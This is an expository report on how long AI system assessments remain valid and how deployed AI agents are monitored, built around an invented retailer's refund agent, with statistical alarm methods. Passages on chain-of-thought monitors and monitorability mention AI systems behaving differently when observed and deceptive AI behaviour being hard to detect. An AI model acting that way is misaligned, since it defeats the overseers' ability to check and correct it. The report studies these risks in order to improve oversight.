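The register relies on people declaring dependencies fully. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, which is suitably cautious. But if an entry lists the model and the prompt and omits the couriers' records, a change to those records will appear to have no effect. The rules also don't cover patches that add up over time, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on them.

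The size of a change can also be a poor guide to its effect. An engineer could easily have called the update behind Grok's antisemitic replies a patch, which leads to a review at most under the default table. Srivastava describes the table as illustrative, and organisations may choose stricter responses.

### Aviation's rules for requalifying tools

In aviation, the apparent size of a change doesn't decide whether engineers have to repeat their checks. DO-330 is a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. A qualified tool might, for example, check code for errors. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, sets out its rules for reusing a tool that has already qualified:

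- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, the engineers can reuse it without requalifying it.
- If only the environment has changed, they can reuse the tool once they have shown that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, they have to requalify it, after an impact analysis that identifies which parts of the earlier work remain valid.

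A change requires requalification if it affects how the tool's output relates to what the certification has to establish, however small the change looks. By that standard, Grok's extra instructions would have required a new assessment, because they affected what the bot said to users.

DO-330 also requires the applicant to show that the qualification still holds after a change. The invented retailer would struggle to do this because it has no access to its supplier's servers and can't show that they work as they did in March. If it applied the rule strictly, it might have to treat its assessment as expired within days. Equivalence is also easier to show for a conventional tool that always gives the same output for the same input. For the refund agent, the retailer would need hundreds of new runs, which amounts to repeating the assessment.

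Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods don't work for AI systems themselves, because engineers can't trace a model's behaviour back to written requirements. He proposes applying those methods to the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts and company policies, which stay the same until somebody edits them. Each document would list the events that end its validity, set a maximum period after which it must be revalidated anyway, and name the person responsible for starting the revalidation. The invented agent's instructions might say, "Revalidate when the model, the refund cap or the returns policy changes, and by 17 June at the latest. The payments manager starts the review."

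Zietsman reports that no published governance instrument in nine regulated sectors requires AI documents to include such a statement. A system prompt therefore stays in force indefinitely by default. Naming a person may be the most useful part of the proposal, since a trigger achieves little if everyone assumes somebody else is watching for it. But a document can be current even though the system it governs has changed. For example, a bug on the supplier's servers could alter how the model follows the refund agent's instructions while the instructions themselves are up to date.

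### An illustrative model of the retest interval

None of these proposals explains how to choose the date. A simple, purely illustrative model shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose material changes, meaning changes that make the assessment wrong, arrive at random at an average rate of r per month. The chance that none has arrived after t months, so that the assessment still holds, is

P(still holds) = e^(−rt)

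If r is 0.1, a material change occurs about once every ten months. The chance that the assessment still holds is then 74% after three months, 55% after six and 30% after a year. By the invented retailer's June review, there would be about a one in four chance that the March result was wrong.

To choose an interval of T months, the retailer has to balance the cost of testing against the cost of relying on a wrong result. If each assessment costs c, testing costs c/T a month. The chance of a material change during the interval is about rT, and such a change will on average arrive halfway through, leaving the result wrong for T/2 months. If a wrong result costs h a month, the expected loss is rT × hT/2 per interval, or hrT/2 a month. Together:

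monthly cost ≈ c/T + hrT/2

This total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T ≈ √(2c/(hr))

With c = $20,000, h = $40,000 and r = 0.1, the best interval is √10, or about 3.2 months. For the retailer, a loss of $40,000 a month would mean 200 extra wrongful refunds at $200 each. Because the formula takes a square root, the monthly loss would have to quadruple to halve the interval.

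The formula slightly overstates the losses for long intervals, and an exact calculation gives just over three and a half months. The difference hardly matters, because the total cost changes little near its minimum. Tests and losses together would cost the retailer about $12,000 a month with an interval of 3.2 months and $13,300 with an interval of six. The total would be $21,900 with monthly tests and $18,400 with yearly ones.

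The model makes several strong assumptions:

- Material changes arrive independently and at a constant rate.
- Each one makes the assessment wrong until the next test, and nobody notices before then.
- The test always reveals the problem, and the retailer fixes it at once.
- The loss accumulates steadily while the assessment is wrong.

Real systems violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Changes can come in clusters, as when three server bugs at Anthropic overlapped within a few weeks in 2025. Tests miss problems, and customers often report them before the next test. Losses can also be sudden. If a shared trick cost the retailer $200,000 in a day, most of the damage would be done before any retest, whether the interval was one month or six.

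The rate r is also hard to estimate. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or about 0.07 a month, but this covers only the supplier's model service and probably includes harmless changes. The retailer could add its own history of edits to prompts, tools and policies, and count how many of them altered test results.

Triggers reduce the rate of material changes that scheduled tests need to catch. If the retailer's triggers caught half of all material changes immediately, scheduled tests would be needed only for the other half, so r would fall to 0.05 and the interval would lengthen to about 4.5 months.

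*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a curve of the same shape for a slightly different quantity, the confidence that the available evidence still justifies a decision. In its scheme, an organisation sets a minimum confidence in advance and recertifies the system when confidence falls below it. If the retailer applied this idea and required at least an 80% chance that its assessment still held, it would have to retest after 2.2 months.

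This approach avoids putting a price on harm, which is useful when the harm is an injury or a breach of privacy. Srivastava and Sah recommend basing the interval on a measured rate of decay rather than on a conventional schedule, but they don't measure that rate. They also say that their smooth curve is only a heuristic, because real evidence often loses its value suddenly and unevenly.

### When one assessment covers successive models

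A developer may want an assessment to cover models it hasn't built yet, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. The assessment's margin then has to allow for progress from one model to the next. The evaluation organisation METR tracks one kind of progress with the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

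METR (2026) found that the time horizons of the leading models on its original set of software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year would need to allow for models that can handle tasks nearly twice as long by the next test.

The growth rate can change. If the doubling time fell by half, to three and a half months, the tasks AI systems can complete would become more than three times as long in six months. A developer who had left room for one doubling would be covered for half as long as planned. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities tracked at METR as also getting harder to measure, so an old rate is a risky basis for a margin.

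The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Developers therefore have a better idea of how fast a margin is shrinking than of how large it was to begin with.

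Tasks that are three times as long aren't necessarily three times as hard, and a model that can do them isn't necessarily three times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

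Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do in practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A developer worried about sabotage within the company might reasonably give more weight to the internal data, while METR's trend may be more relevant to self-contained software tasks. Either way, the developer needs to measure the dangerous capability itself, because a longer time horizon is only indirect evidence of it.

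The doubling time describes how new models compare with older ones, so it does not apply to a single frozen model. If the invented retailer's supplier keeps the model fixed, its weights will be the same in September as in March. Better tools or prompts could let the agent handle longer tasks, but the retailer can treat those changes to the configured system as triggers. The risk could still rise while the agent stays the same, because fraudsters can use the newest models to write more convincing stories.

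## What does continuous monitoring observe, and what does it miss?

The retest interval was calculated as if nobody would notice a harmful change until the next scheduled test. Operators monitor a live system to notice such changes sooner. They notice sooner when more information about a failure reaches someone who can act on it, but much of it can be lost before then.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one of the retailer's couriers changes "delivered" to "left with neighbour" in late April, and the refund agent begins to misread some delivery records. On 2 May, a customer reports a missing parcel that is actually next door, and the agent refunds $85. The agent makes ten such mistakes in 1,000 requests that day.

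### One refund's path through the system

For the $85 refund, the model's supplier initially stores the conversation, the retailer's order system stores the lookup, and the payment service stores the transfer. Nobody can see that the payment was wrong without joining these records. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about this kind of fragmented logging. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that nobody can record the state of every agent in a group at the same instant, because messages between agents take time.

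The usual remedy is to give each request an identifier that every component writes into its log. The retailer can do this for components it controls, but it may still save too little, for example by recording that the lookup succeeded but not the text it returned. Some use is never logged, such as when an employee enters a customer's question into a chatbot on a personal account.

Before anyone reads the record, software removes names, addresses and card numbers. A crude filter might delete the courier's whole note because it contains the neighbour's house number. If the filter also removes the customer number, nobody can see that one person has reported five lost parcels in a month. Replacing the number with a random code preserves that pattern, but timestamps and details of what an agent did may still help an outsider identify the customer. Filters also miss sensitive material. Rao and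 colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which detectors for personal information mostly missed what was sensitive in sexually explicit stories.

Some developers respond by looking only at summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with its Clio tool. Others keep detailed monitoring inside the organisation and rely on other safeguards there. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. In the refund example, a summary reading "many customers ask about late parcels" would protect everybody's privacy but would not help anyone find the $85.

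Automated screening comes next. Simple rules can catch a refund above $200 or a second refund on one order, but the $85 payment breaks neither. A classifier, often another language model, can judge whether the payment was justified, but it may misread "left with neighbour" the same way the agent did, especially if both run on the same model.

People then review some of the records. At five minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours a day, or about ten full-time employees. Several workshop participants named cost as a barrier, and one saw only two solutions, which were to make monitoring cheap or to find companies willing to pay for expensive monitoring. Operators can save money by running cheap checks on everything and expensive ones only on what the cheap checks flag. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a series of layers for the company's internal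 monitoring, from probes that read a model's internal activity, through a reviewing model and an investigating agent, to a human response. In any system where later checks run only on what the first one flags, a failure that the first check misses gets no further review.

Human overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and introduce errors and biases of their own (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). Badly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For example, a clerk who has five minutes per record and no way to ask the courier can do little except accept the agent's explanation.

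With made-up figures, the ten wrongful refunds of 2 May might fare like this.

| Stage | Wrongful refunds still visible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 10 | |
| Logging | 9 | One lookup was saved without the courier's words |
| Privacy filtering | 8 | The filter deleted one courier's note with the address |
| Automated screening | 6 | The classifier misread two records as the agent had |
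| Human review | 3 | Screening also flagged 30 correct decisions, and staff had time for half of the 36 |
| Confirmation | 2 | A reviewer accepted the agent's explanation in one case |

Two confirmed mistakes would cost the retailer at most $400, well within its limit of $1,000 a day, but ten could cost it $2,000. The reviewed cases also give a poor estimate of the overall rate of mistakes, because the software picked them for looking suspicious. Two of the 18 cases were confirmed mistakes, which is 11%, while the true rate is 1%.

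To estimate the true rate, staff have to check a random sample of all requests, including those the software passed. Random samples are an inefficient way to find failures. If staff checked 200 random requests a week and 1% had ended in a wrongful refund, they would find two on average, and in about one week in seven they would find none. An operator therefore needs to review flagged cases for examples to learn from, as well as random ones to estimate roughly how common the problem is.

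The confirmed cases then go into a total, where they can be missed again. If the courier carries a tenth of the retailer's parcels, a chart for all couriers will dilute the problem tenfold. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the same point about medical software, where an average can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients. A separate chart for each courier would show the problem more clearly, but only if somebody thought to divide the data that way. Each chart would also cover fewer cases and so vary more from week to week, which makes it harder to choose an alert threshold.

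An alert only helps if it reaches somebody who can fix the cause. One workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly, and another asked who could act on a finding. Gaube and colleagues treat intervention as separate from monitoring and stress that overseers need both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to take it.

They recommend at least three layers of oversight, which the retailer could assign to different people. In real-time oversight, a clerk cancels the $85 refund before the bank sends it overnight. In systemic oversight, a developer reviews many cases together and adds an explanation of the courier's new wording to the agent's instructions. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the company's legal and contractual duties, for example by insisting on a new assessment. If the alert goes only to the clerk,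 the agent will probably make ten more wrongful payments the next day.

### What the different signals can reveal

Besides screening customers' conversations, the retailer could rerun its scripted requests on the live system every night, with the final transfer disabled. This would probably expose a bad model update within a day, but not the courier's new wording or anything else the script doesn't contain.

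A fixed test can also lose its value through overuse. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it) and the streetlight effect (people search where data are easiest to get). A team that sees the same 200 cases on its dashboard every morning will be tempted to focus on fixing those cases.

Classifiers that run on real traffic don't have this weakness, because customers keep sending requests that no script's author imagined. But a classifier finds only the problems it was built or instructed to look for, and it can't observe a user's intent. Clio's developers say their tool cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. An honest customer and a fraudster may send the retailer the same sentence about a lost parcel.

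User reports often come from people who know what happened, but they cover some errors much better than others. A customer whose valid claim the agent refused will complain, while one who received money by mistake has little reason to. Complaints are therefore a good signal of wrongful refusals but almost useless for detecting mistaken payments, the risk the retailer set out to measure. Participants also warned that people ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Others never report a problem because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

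When staff correct an AI system, they are judging its output as part of their normal work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes the rate of these overrides among the indicators that hospitals should monitor, along with the number of alerts and how quickly users respond. The indicators are easier to interpret together. If overrides fall by half, the system may have improved, or tired staff may have stopped checking. If response time also dropped from a minute to four seconds, that would suggest staff had stopped checking.

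This signal disappears once staff leave the process. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals ordinarily audit discrepancies between readings, but they can't do this if no radiologist reads the X-ray. The paper suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. The invented retailer has the same problem with refunds of up to $200, which its agent pays without anyone's approval.

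Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, sometimes at another organisation. The retailer might read about a trick that worked on a competitor before anyone tries it on its own agent. But the reports are patchy. Rao and colleagues found complaints that each public database uses its own criteria, that "AI incident" has no clear definition, that collections depend on news coverage, and that organisations have little incentive to report. Medicine has had longer to organise reporting, yet the chest X-ray paper describes the reporting rate for medical devices as typically low. Incident counts also can't be converted into failure rates without knowing how many times the systems were used.

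Field studies, in which researchers study a system where people use it, can uncover things that no log contains. A researcher might pick 100 of the invented agent's refunds and phone the customer and the courier about each one. The researcher might also sit with the customer-service team and learn that clerks have begun telling friends which phrases get a refund. Such studies are slow and expensive. One workshop participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on human-subjects research.

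### Where practitioners get stuck

Many of these complaints come from NIST AI 800-4, which sorts them into six categories of monitoring. The table gives one obstacle for each category and a question the invented retailer might ask.

| Category | Question for the invented retailer | Obstacle that practitioners or papers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still refuse false claims? | Too few trusted answers to compare outputs with |
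| Operational | Does the order lookup respond in time? | Logs scattered across many components |
| Human factors | Do customers understand why the agent refused? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
| Security | Is somebody tricking the agent? | Deceptive behaviour by AI systems is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the agent follow consumer law? | Policies are complex, vary by place and keep changing |
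| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers fare worse? | Incident logs capture single events better than widespread effects |

These findings come from two reviewers who sorted workshop comments by theme and applied the same labels to excerpts from the 87 papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments than of the literature, while security was more prominent in the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors.

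The method can show what worries people who monitor AI systems, but not how often monitoring fails or which obstacle causes the most harm. The organisers worked from notes instead of recordings. The literature search began with a handful of papers that NIST's own experts had picked, and it stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out almost a year and a half of work on agents. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews a larger set of 136 papers on older and newer kinds of system. It also describes gaps in practice, including disconnects between academic research and what practitioners publish elsewhere.

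### When the right answer comes late

The retailer may not learn whether a refund was correct until the courier answers an enquiry three weeks later, and if nobody enquires, it may never find out.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because doctors find out only later whether a patient had it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured how version 2 of a widely used model from the medical records company Epic performed at several US institutions. The study compares hospitals rather than following one over the years, but it still gives a good idea of how much a deployed model's surroundings can matter.

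Its main measure is how well the model's scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing. This ranged from 0.82 at one institution to 0.92 at another. The institutions differed more in the alert thresholds they needed. Each hospital has to choose a score above which the software alerts staff, and to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one institution would have had to set it at 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and no error message would have appeared.

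At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The typical warning came 1.9 hours ahead at one institution and 10.3 hours ahead at another. A hospital whose patients or record-keeping changed over several years could plausibly see similar shifts, and would need its own reliable labels to notice them.

There is broader evidence that models get worse with time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The pairs came from several fields, and the paper warns against taking 91% as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

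Even with complete records, people may disagree about the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* scored one model's predictions against three definitions of sepsis in current use. When predicting sepsis eight hours ahead, the model scored 0.86 under one definition, 0.84 under another, and lower under the third. A hospital that switched definitions could therefore see the model's measured performance change even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

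The same study split the results by ward, using the definition that gave 0.84. The model scored 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A change in the mix of patients alone could therefore change the overall score, as with the retailer's subscription promotion.

Acting on an alert can also make it harder to tell whether the alert was correct. When doctors treat a patient early because of a warning, sepsis may never develop, and the warning is then recorded as a false alarm. Similarly, if the retailer's staff cancel a suspicious refund and never check whether the customer was telling the truth, they don't learn whether the suspicion was right.

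Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor AI systems with fewer labels. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a group of models that assesses each of another program's findings of bleeding in the brain, so that doctors know how much confidence to place in it. The current practice is to compare the program's outputs afterwards with labels that radiologists produce by hand, which takes a lot of work.

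*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also relies on disagreement, but uses it to judge whether a model has deteriorated overall. If models that agreed on familiar data give different answers on new data, at least one must be wrong. Even without knowing which one, the operator can tell that the old test results are a poor guide to the new data. The method requires a model whose internals the operator can adjust, so the invented retailer would struggle to use it on a rented model. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because five models could all misclassify "left with neighbour" as "lost".

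A much simpler check would have worked better for the refunds of 2 May. If the retailer had kept a daily count of each status in its couriers' records, a new phrase would have stood out on the first morning. The count needs no labels, but it shows only that an input has changed. Most such changes are harmless, so somebody still has to look at a few cases and decide whether the agent handles them correctly.

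*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that hospitals still frequently monitor radiology software through informal user feedback, audits of past cases and reports of harm. It describes these methods as inconsistent and resource-intensive, and says they may not reveal a new problem promptly.

### Harms that no single conversation reveals

Better labels don't help much when every individual decision looks reasonable. Suppose the invented agent approves 90% of refund requests in English but 86% of equally good requests in Spanish, because it asks Spanish speakers for slightly more proof. A reviewer who read 50 conversations in each language would expect about 45 approvals in English and 43 in Spanish, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 conversations in each language, the reviewer would expect about 1,800 and 1,720, a gap that chance would very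 rarely produce.

Incident reporting is poorly suited to harms like this. Rao and colleagues cite a paper's question about how a reporting system could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. No customer in the example knows what the agent would have asked in another language, so nobody has an incident to report.

The answer is to compare large groups over a long period, but this raises the privacy problem. The retailer can detect the language of a message without learning anything else about its sender, but it would need more personal information to check whether the agent treats older customers worse. Workshop participants wanted to know who uses AI systems, because the stakes change if the users are children or doctors, but gathering that information without identifying people remains an unsolved problem. Volunteers in a field study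 could agree to share some of it, though they may differ from other customers.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained network and run it on their own computer, so the developer can't observe some of the model's effects at all. One participant described these models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants gave the example of people adapting a model to generate images of child sexual abuse, and said that many organisations weren't monitoring for such violations of their terms.

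Companies that run open-weight models can monitor their own systems, often in more detail than customers of a closed service can. If the retailer hosted its agent's model itself, it would have all the logs and could be sure that nobody else had changed the weights. It could also share its findings with the developer. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not report what they do with it, so in those cases the developer has to rely on outside investigators, incident reports and its own tests from before release.

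### Stopping harm before it happens

The usual form of monitoring is least useful when a single failure does serious and permanent damage. Suppose that once in 100,000 requests the invented agent tells one customer another customer's home address. At 1,000 requests a day, the first case would take 100 days to appear on average. Even a perfect monitor would detect it only after the address had been disclosed. Slower problems can also do harm before they are detected. The paper on digital health notes that by the time clinicians notice that a model has declined, it may already have harmed patients.

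One answer is to check an action before it takes effect. The retailer could hold each reply for a second while software looks for addresses that don't belong to the customer. It could also delay actions that are hard to reverse, as it already does with refunds, which the bank sends overnight. Both measures make customers wait longer, and the check will sometimes block a legitimate reply.

Developers increasingly use language models to monitor AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for such a monitor to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), or both. Taylor and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. They consider monitoring increasingly important because developers can't yet guarantee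 that agents will behave as intended, and they cite recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing.

The refund of 2 May shows why the agent's reasoning is worth reading. Its entry in the payment log, $85 for a lost parcel, looks ordinary. The reasoning might contain the sentence "The status is not 'delivered', so the parcel is lost", which would reveal the mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It describes the leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, but warns that different training methods or larger models could reduce monitorability. The retailer would benefit only if its supplier let it see the reasoning.

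AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends partly on the system being monitored, so a company that buys a better monitor can still see less than before if its new agent leaves less evidence.

The primer cautions that many current methods are new and that researchers do not understand their effectiveness or limits well. AISI had already warned in May 2026 that some of the most useful methods could degrade as AI develops. Since then, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in the models they test, and many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An AI system may also behave differently when it is observed, so a clean monitoring record, like a clean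 test result, can make a system look safer than it is.

This calls for caution about monitors, but they are still worth using, because a monitor that catches most wrongful payments prevents most of the losses. But a monitor's accuracy is itself measured by testing one version of an agent. If the invented retailer found in March that its monitor caught 80% of deliberately planted mistakes, that figure would apply to the March agent. When the supplier replaces the model, the new one may explain its decisions more briefly or in different words, so the retailer has to plant the mistakes again to find out how many the monitor now catches.

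## How does a monitor tell a real change from noise?

Suppose the invented retailer's staff review 500 randomly chosen refund conversations every week. The agent wrongly pays a refund in 0.2% of conversations, so they find one failure a week on average. Even if the agent doesn't change, about four weeks a year will have three or more failures by chance, and each time somebody has to decide whether the agent has got worse. A good alarm rule keeps false alarms rare without adding much to the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alert it causes.

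### The cost of looking often

Statistical tests usually come with a false alarm rate, often 5%, that applies to a single look. If the retailer ran such a test on fresh data every week for a year, and the agent never changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

The retailer should expect two or three false alarms that year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slow to investigate the next alert.

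Checking a growing dataset repeatedly has a similar effect, because each check gives the estimate another chance to cross the line by luck. Scientists do this when they keep adding subjects until a result looks significant. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the problem with an ordinary statistical bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, but when they rechecked it after each new observation, the share of simulations with at least one error soon passed 10%.

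The simplest remedy is to make each weekly test stricter. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, the retailer could divide 5% by 52 and allow each test a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. For an agent that averages one failure a week, staff would then raise an alarm only if they found at least six in a week. But this rule doesn't take earlier weeks into account. Three weeks in a row with four failures each would not trigger an alarm, although the chance of that at the old failure rate is less than one in 100,000.

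### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from successive weeks. The retailer first chooses the increase in the failure rate that it most wants to detect. Suppose it chooses a rise from 0.2% to 1%, twice its limit of 0.5%. Such a rise would increase the expected number of failures among the 500 conversations reviewed each week from one to five.

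For each week's count, x, the chart compares how probable that count would be at the two failure rates. Rare, independent failures roughly follow a Poisson distribution, for which the ratio of the two probabilities is 5^x × e^(−4). The logarithm of this ratio is added to a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + x ln 5 − 4)

The retailer raises an alarm when the score reaches 5. Two failures in a week lower the score by 0.8, and three raise it by 0.8, so it tends to climb only if staff find more than about 2.5 failures a week. That is 0.5% of the reviewed conversations, which happens to match the retailer's limit. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

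Here is how the score might move if the failure rate rose at the start of the fourth week.

| Week | True failure rate | Failures found | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1% | 4 | +2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1% | 3 | +0.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1% | 5 | +4.0 | 7.3 (alarm) |

A betting argument shows that false alarms are at least 148 weeks apart on average. In it, a gambler bets a new dollar every week that the failure rate has just risen to 1%, and leaves all earlier bets in play. Each week, every bet is multiplied by 5^x × e^(−4). While the failure rate is still 0.2%, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. The score reaches 5 only when one of the bets has grown to at least e^5, or about $148, so a gambler who stops at the alarm holds at least that much. In a fair game, gamblers on average get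 back what they put in, so this one must have put in at least $148 on average, which takes at least 148 weeks at a dollar a week.

Podkopaev and Ramdas credit the general form of this bound to Gary Lorden, who published it in 1971. The bound is conservative here because the score usually jumps well past 5 when it crosses that threshold. A direct calculation for the retailer's chart gives an average of about 1,200 weeks, or 23 years.

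Once the failure rate rises to 1%, the score climbs by about 4 a week. If the score starts at zero, the alarm comes after the first week 38% of the time and within two weeks 71% of the time, with an average delay of just over two weeks.

The table compares the chart with two rules that look at each week separately.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 1% | Average delay if it rises to 0.6% |
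|---|---|---|---|
| Four failures in one week | 53 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Six failures in one week | 1,700 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Cumulative score of 5 | 1,200 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 6 weeks |

The chart's main advantage over the six-failure rule is that it catches small increases in half the time. But if an investigation costs very little, the retailer might reasonably prefer the four-failure rule and accept about one false alarm a year.

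Wrongful refunds add up even when the alarm comes quickly. The hypothetical agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, so at a failure rate of 1% it would make about 140 wrongful refunds in the two weeks before the alarm, compared with 28 at the old rate. Those 140 would cost up to $28,000, and the reviewers would have seen about ten of them. If staff also had to wait three weeks for couriers to confirm what happened to each parcel, the delay would grow to about five weeks and the total to 350 wrongful refunds.

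The false alarm figures also depend on the ordinary failure rate being 0.2%. The retailer's 1,000 clean test runs could not rule out a rate of 0.3%, at which the alarm would go off about every 120 weeks even if the agent was within its limit and nothing had changed. So the retailer needs several months of reviewed conversations to set the baseline.

### Intervals that stay valid at every check

A cumulative sum chart signals a change but does not estimate the failure rate. To estimate the rate, the retailer can use a confidence sequence, which gives a range that the retailer can recalculate after every conversation and act on at any time.

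An ordinary 95% confidence interval makes a promise about one sample size, chosen in advance. If C_t is the interval after t conversations and p is the true failure rate, the promise is that, for each t taken separately,

P(p is in C_t) ≥ 0.95

A confidence sequence makes a stronger promise:

P(p is in C_t for every t) ≥ 0.95

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs from ordinary intervals mainly in putting "for every t" inside the probability. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, however many times the retailer looks, whereas ordinary intervals have a 5% chance of error at each look.

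The guarantee comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Let M_t be the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. Then, for any α between 0 and 1,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. To build a confidence sequence, a statistician sets up a separate bet against every possible failure rate, which is fair if that rate is the true one. The statistician rules out a rate once the bet against it grows to $20, and the remaining rates form the interval. Because the bet against the true rate is fair, the chance of ever ruling that rate out is at most 5%.

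This protection makes the intervals wider. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) report that one of their methods stays within twice the width of ordinary intervals over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. For right-or-wrong outcomes, one of their simpler formulas gives a margin of about 2 percentage points after 10,000 conversations, which is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 1%. Methods that adapt to how much the outcomes vary give much tighter bounds when failures are rare.

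Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build an alarm for deployed models. They calculate an upper bound on the model's average loss from labelled data collected before release, and a lower bound on its average loss in use. The loss can be any bounded score, such as 1 for a wrongful payment and 0 otherwise. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The retailer could set its limit of 0.5% by adding a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points to its upper bound of 0.3%. If the true average loss never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%. A cumulative sum chart has a weaker guarantee, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

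The method with the stronger guarantee can take a long time to detect a change. It tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. Suppose the invented agent fails at a rate of 0.2% for 40 weeks and then at 1%. The average would take another 24 weeks to reach 0.5%, and the lower bound would reach it later still.

One remedy is to start a new test at every time step, as the cumulative sum chart in effect does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) instead compares a confidence sequence that runs forward from the start with one that runs backward from the latest data. If the two intervals don't overlap, something has changed. For harmful shifts in a model's inputs, detection is faster on average when the increase in loss is larger.

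### When the inputs change but the risk does not

All of these methods require knowing which outputs were wrong. Counting changes in the inputs takes much less work and would have exposed the courier's new wording on the first morning. But input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rise in risk.

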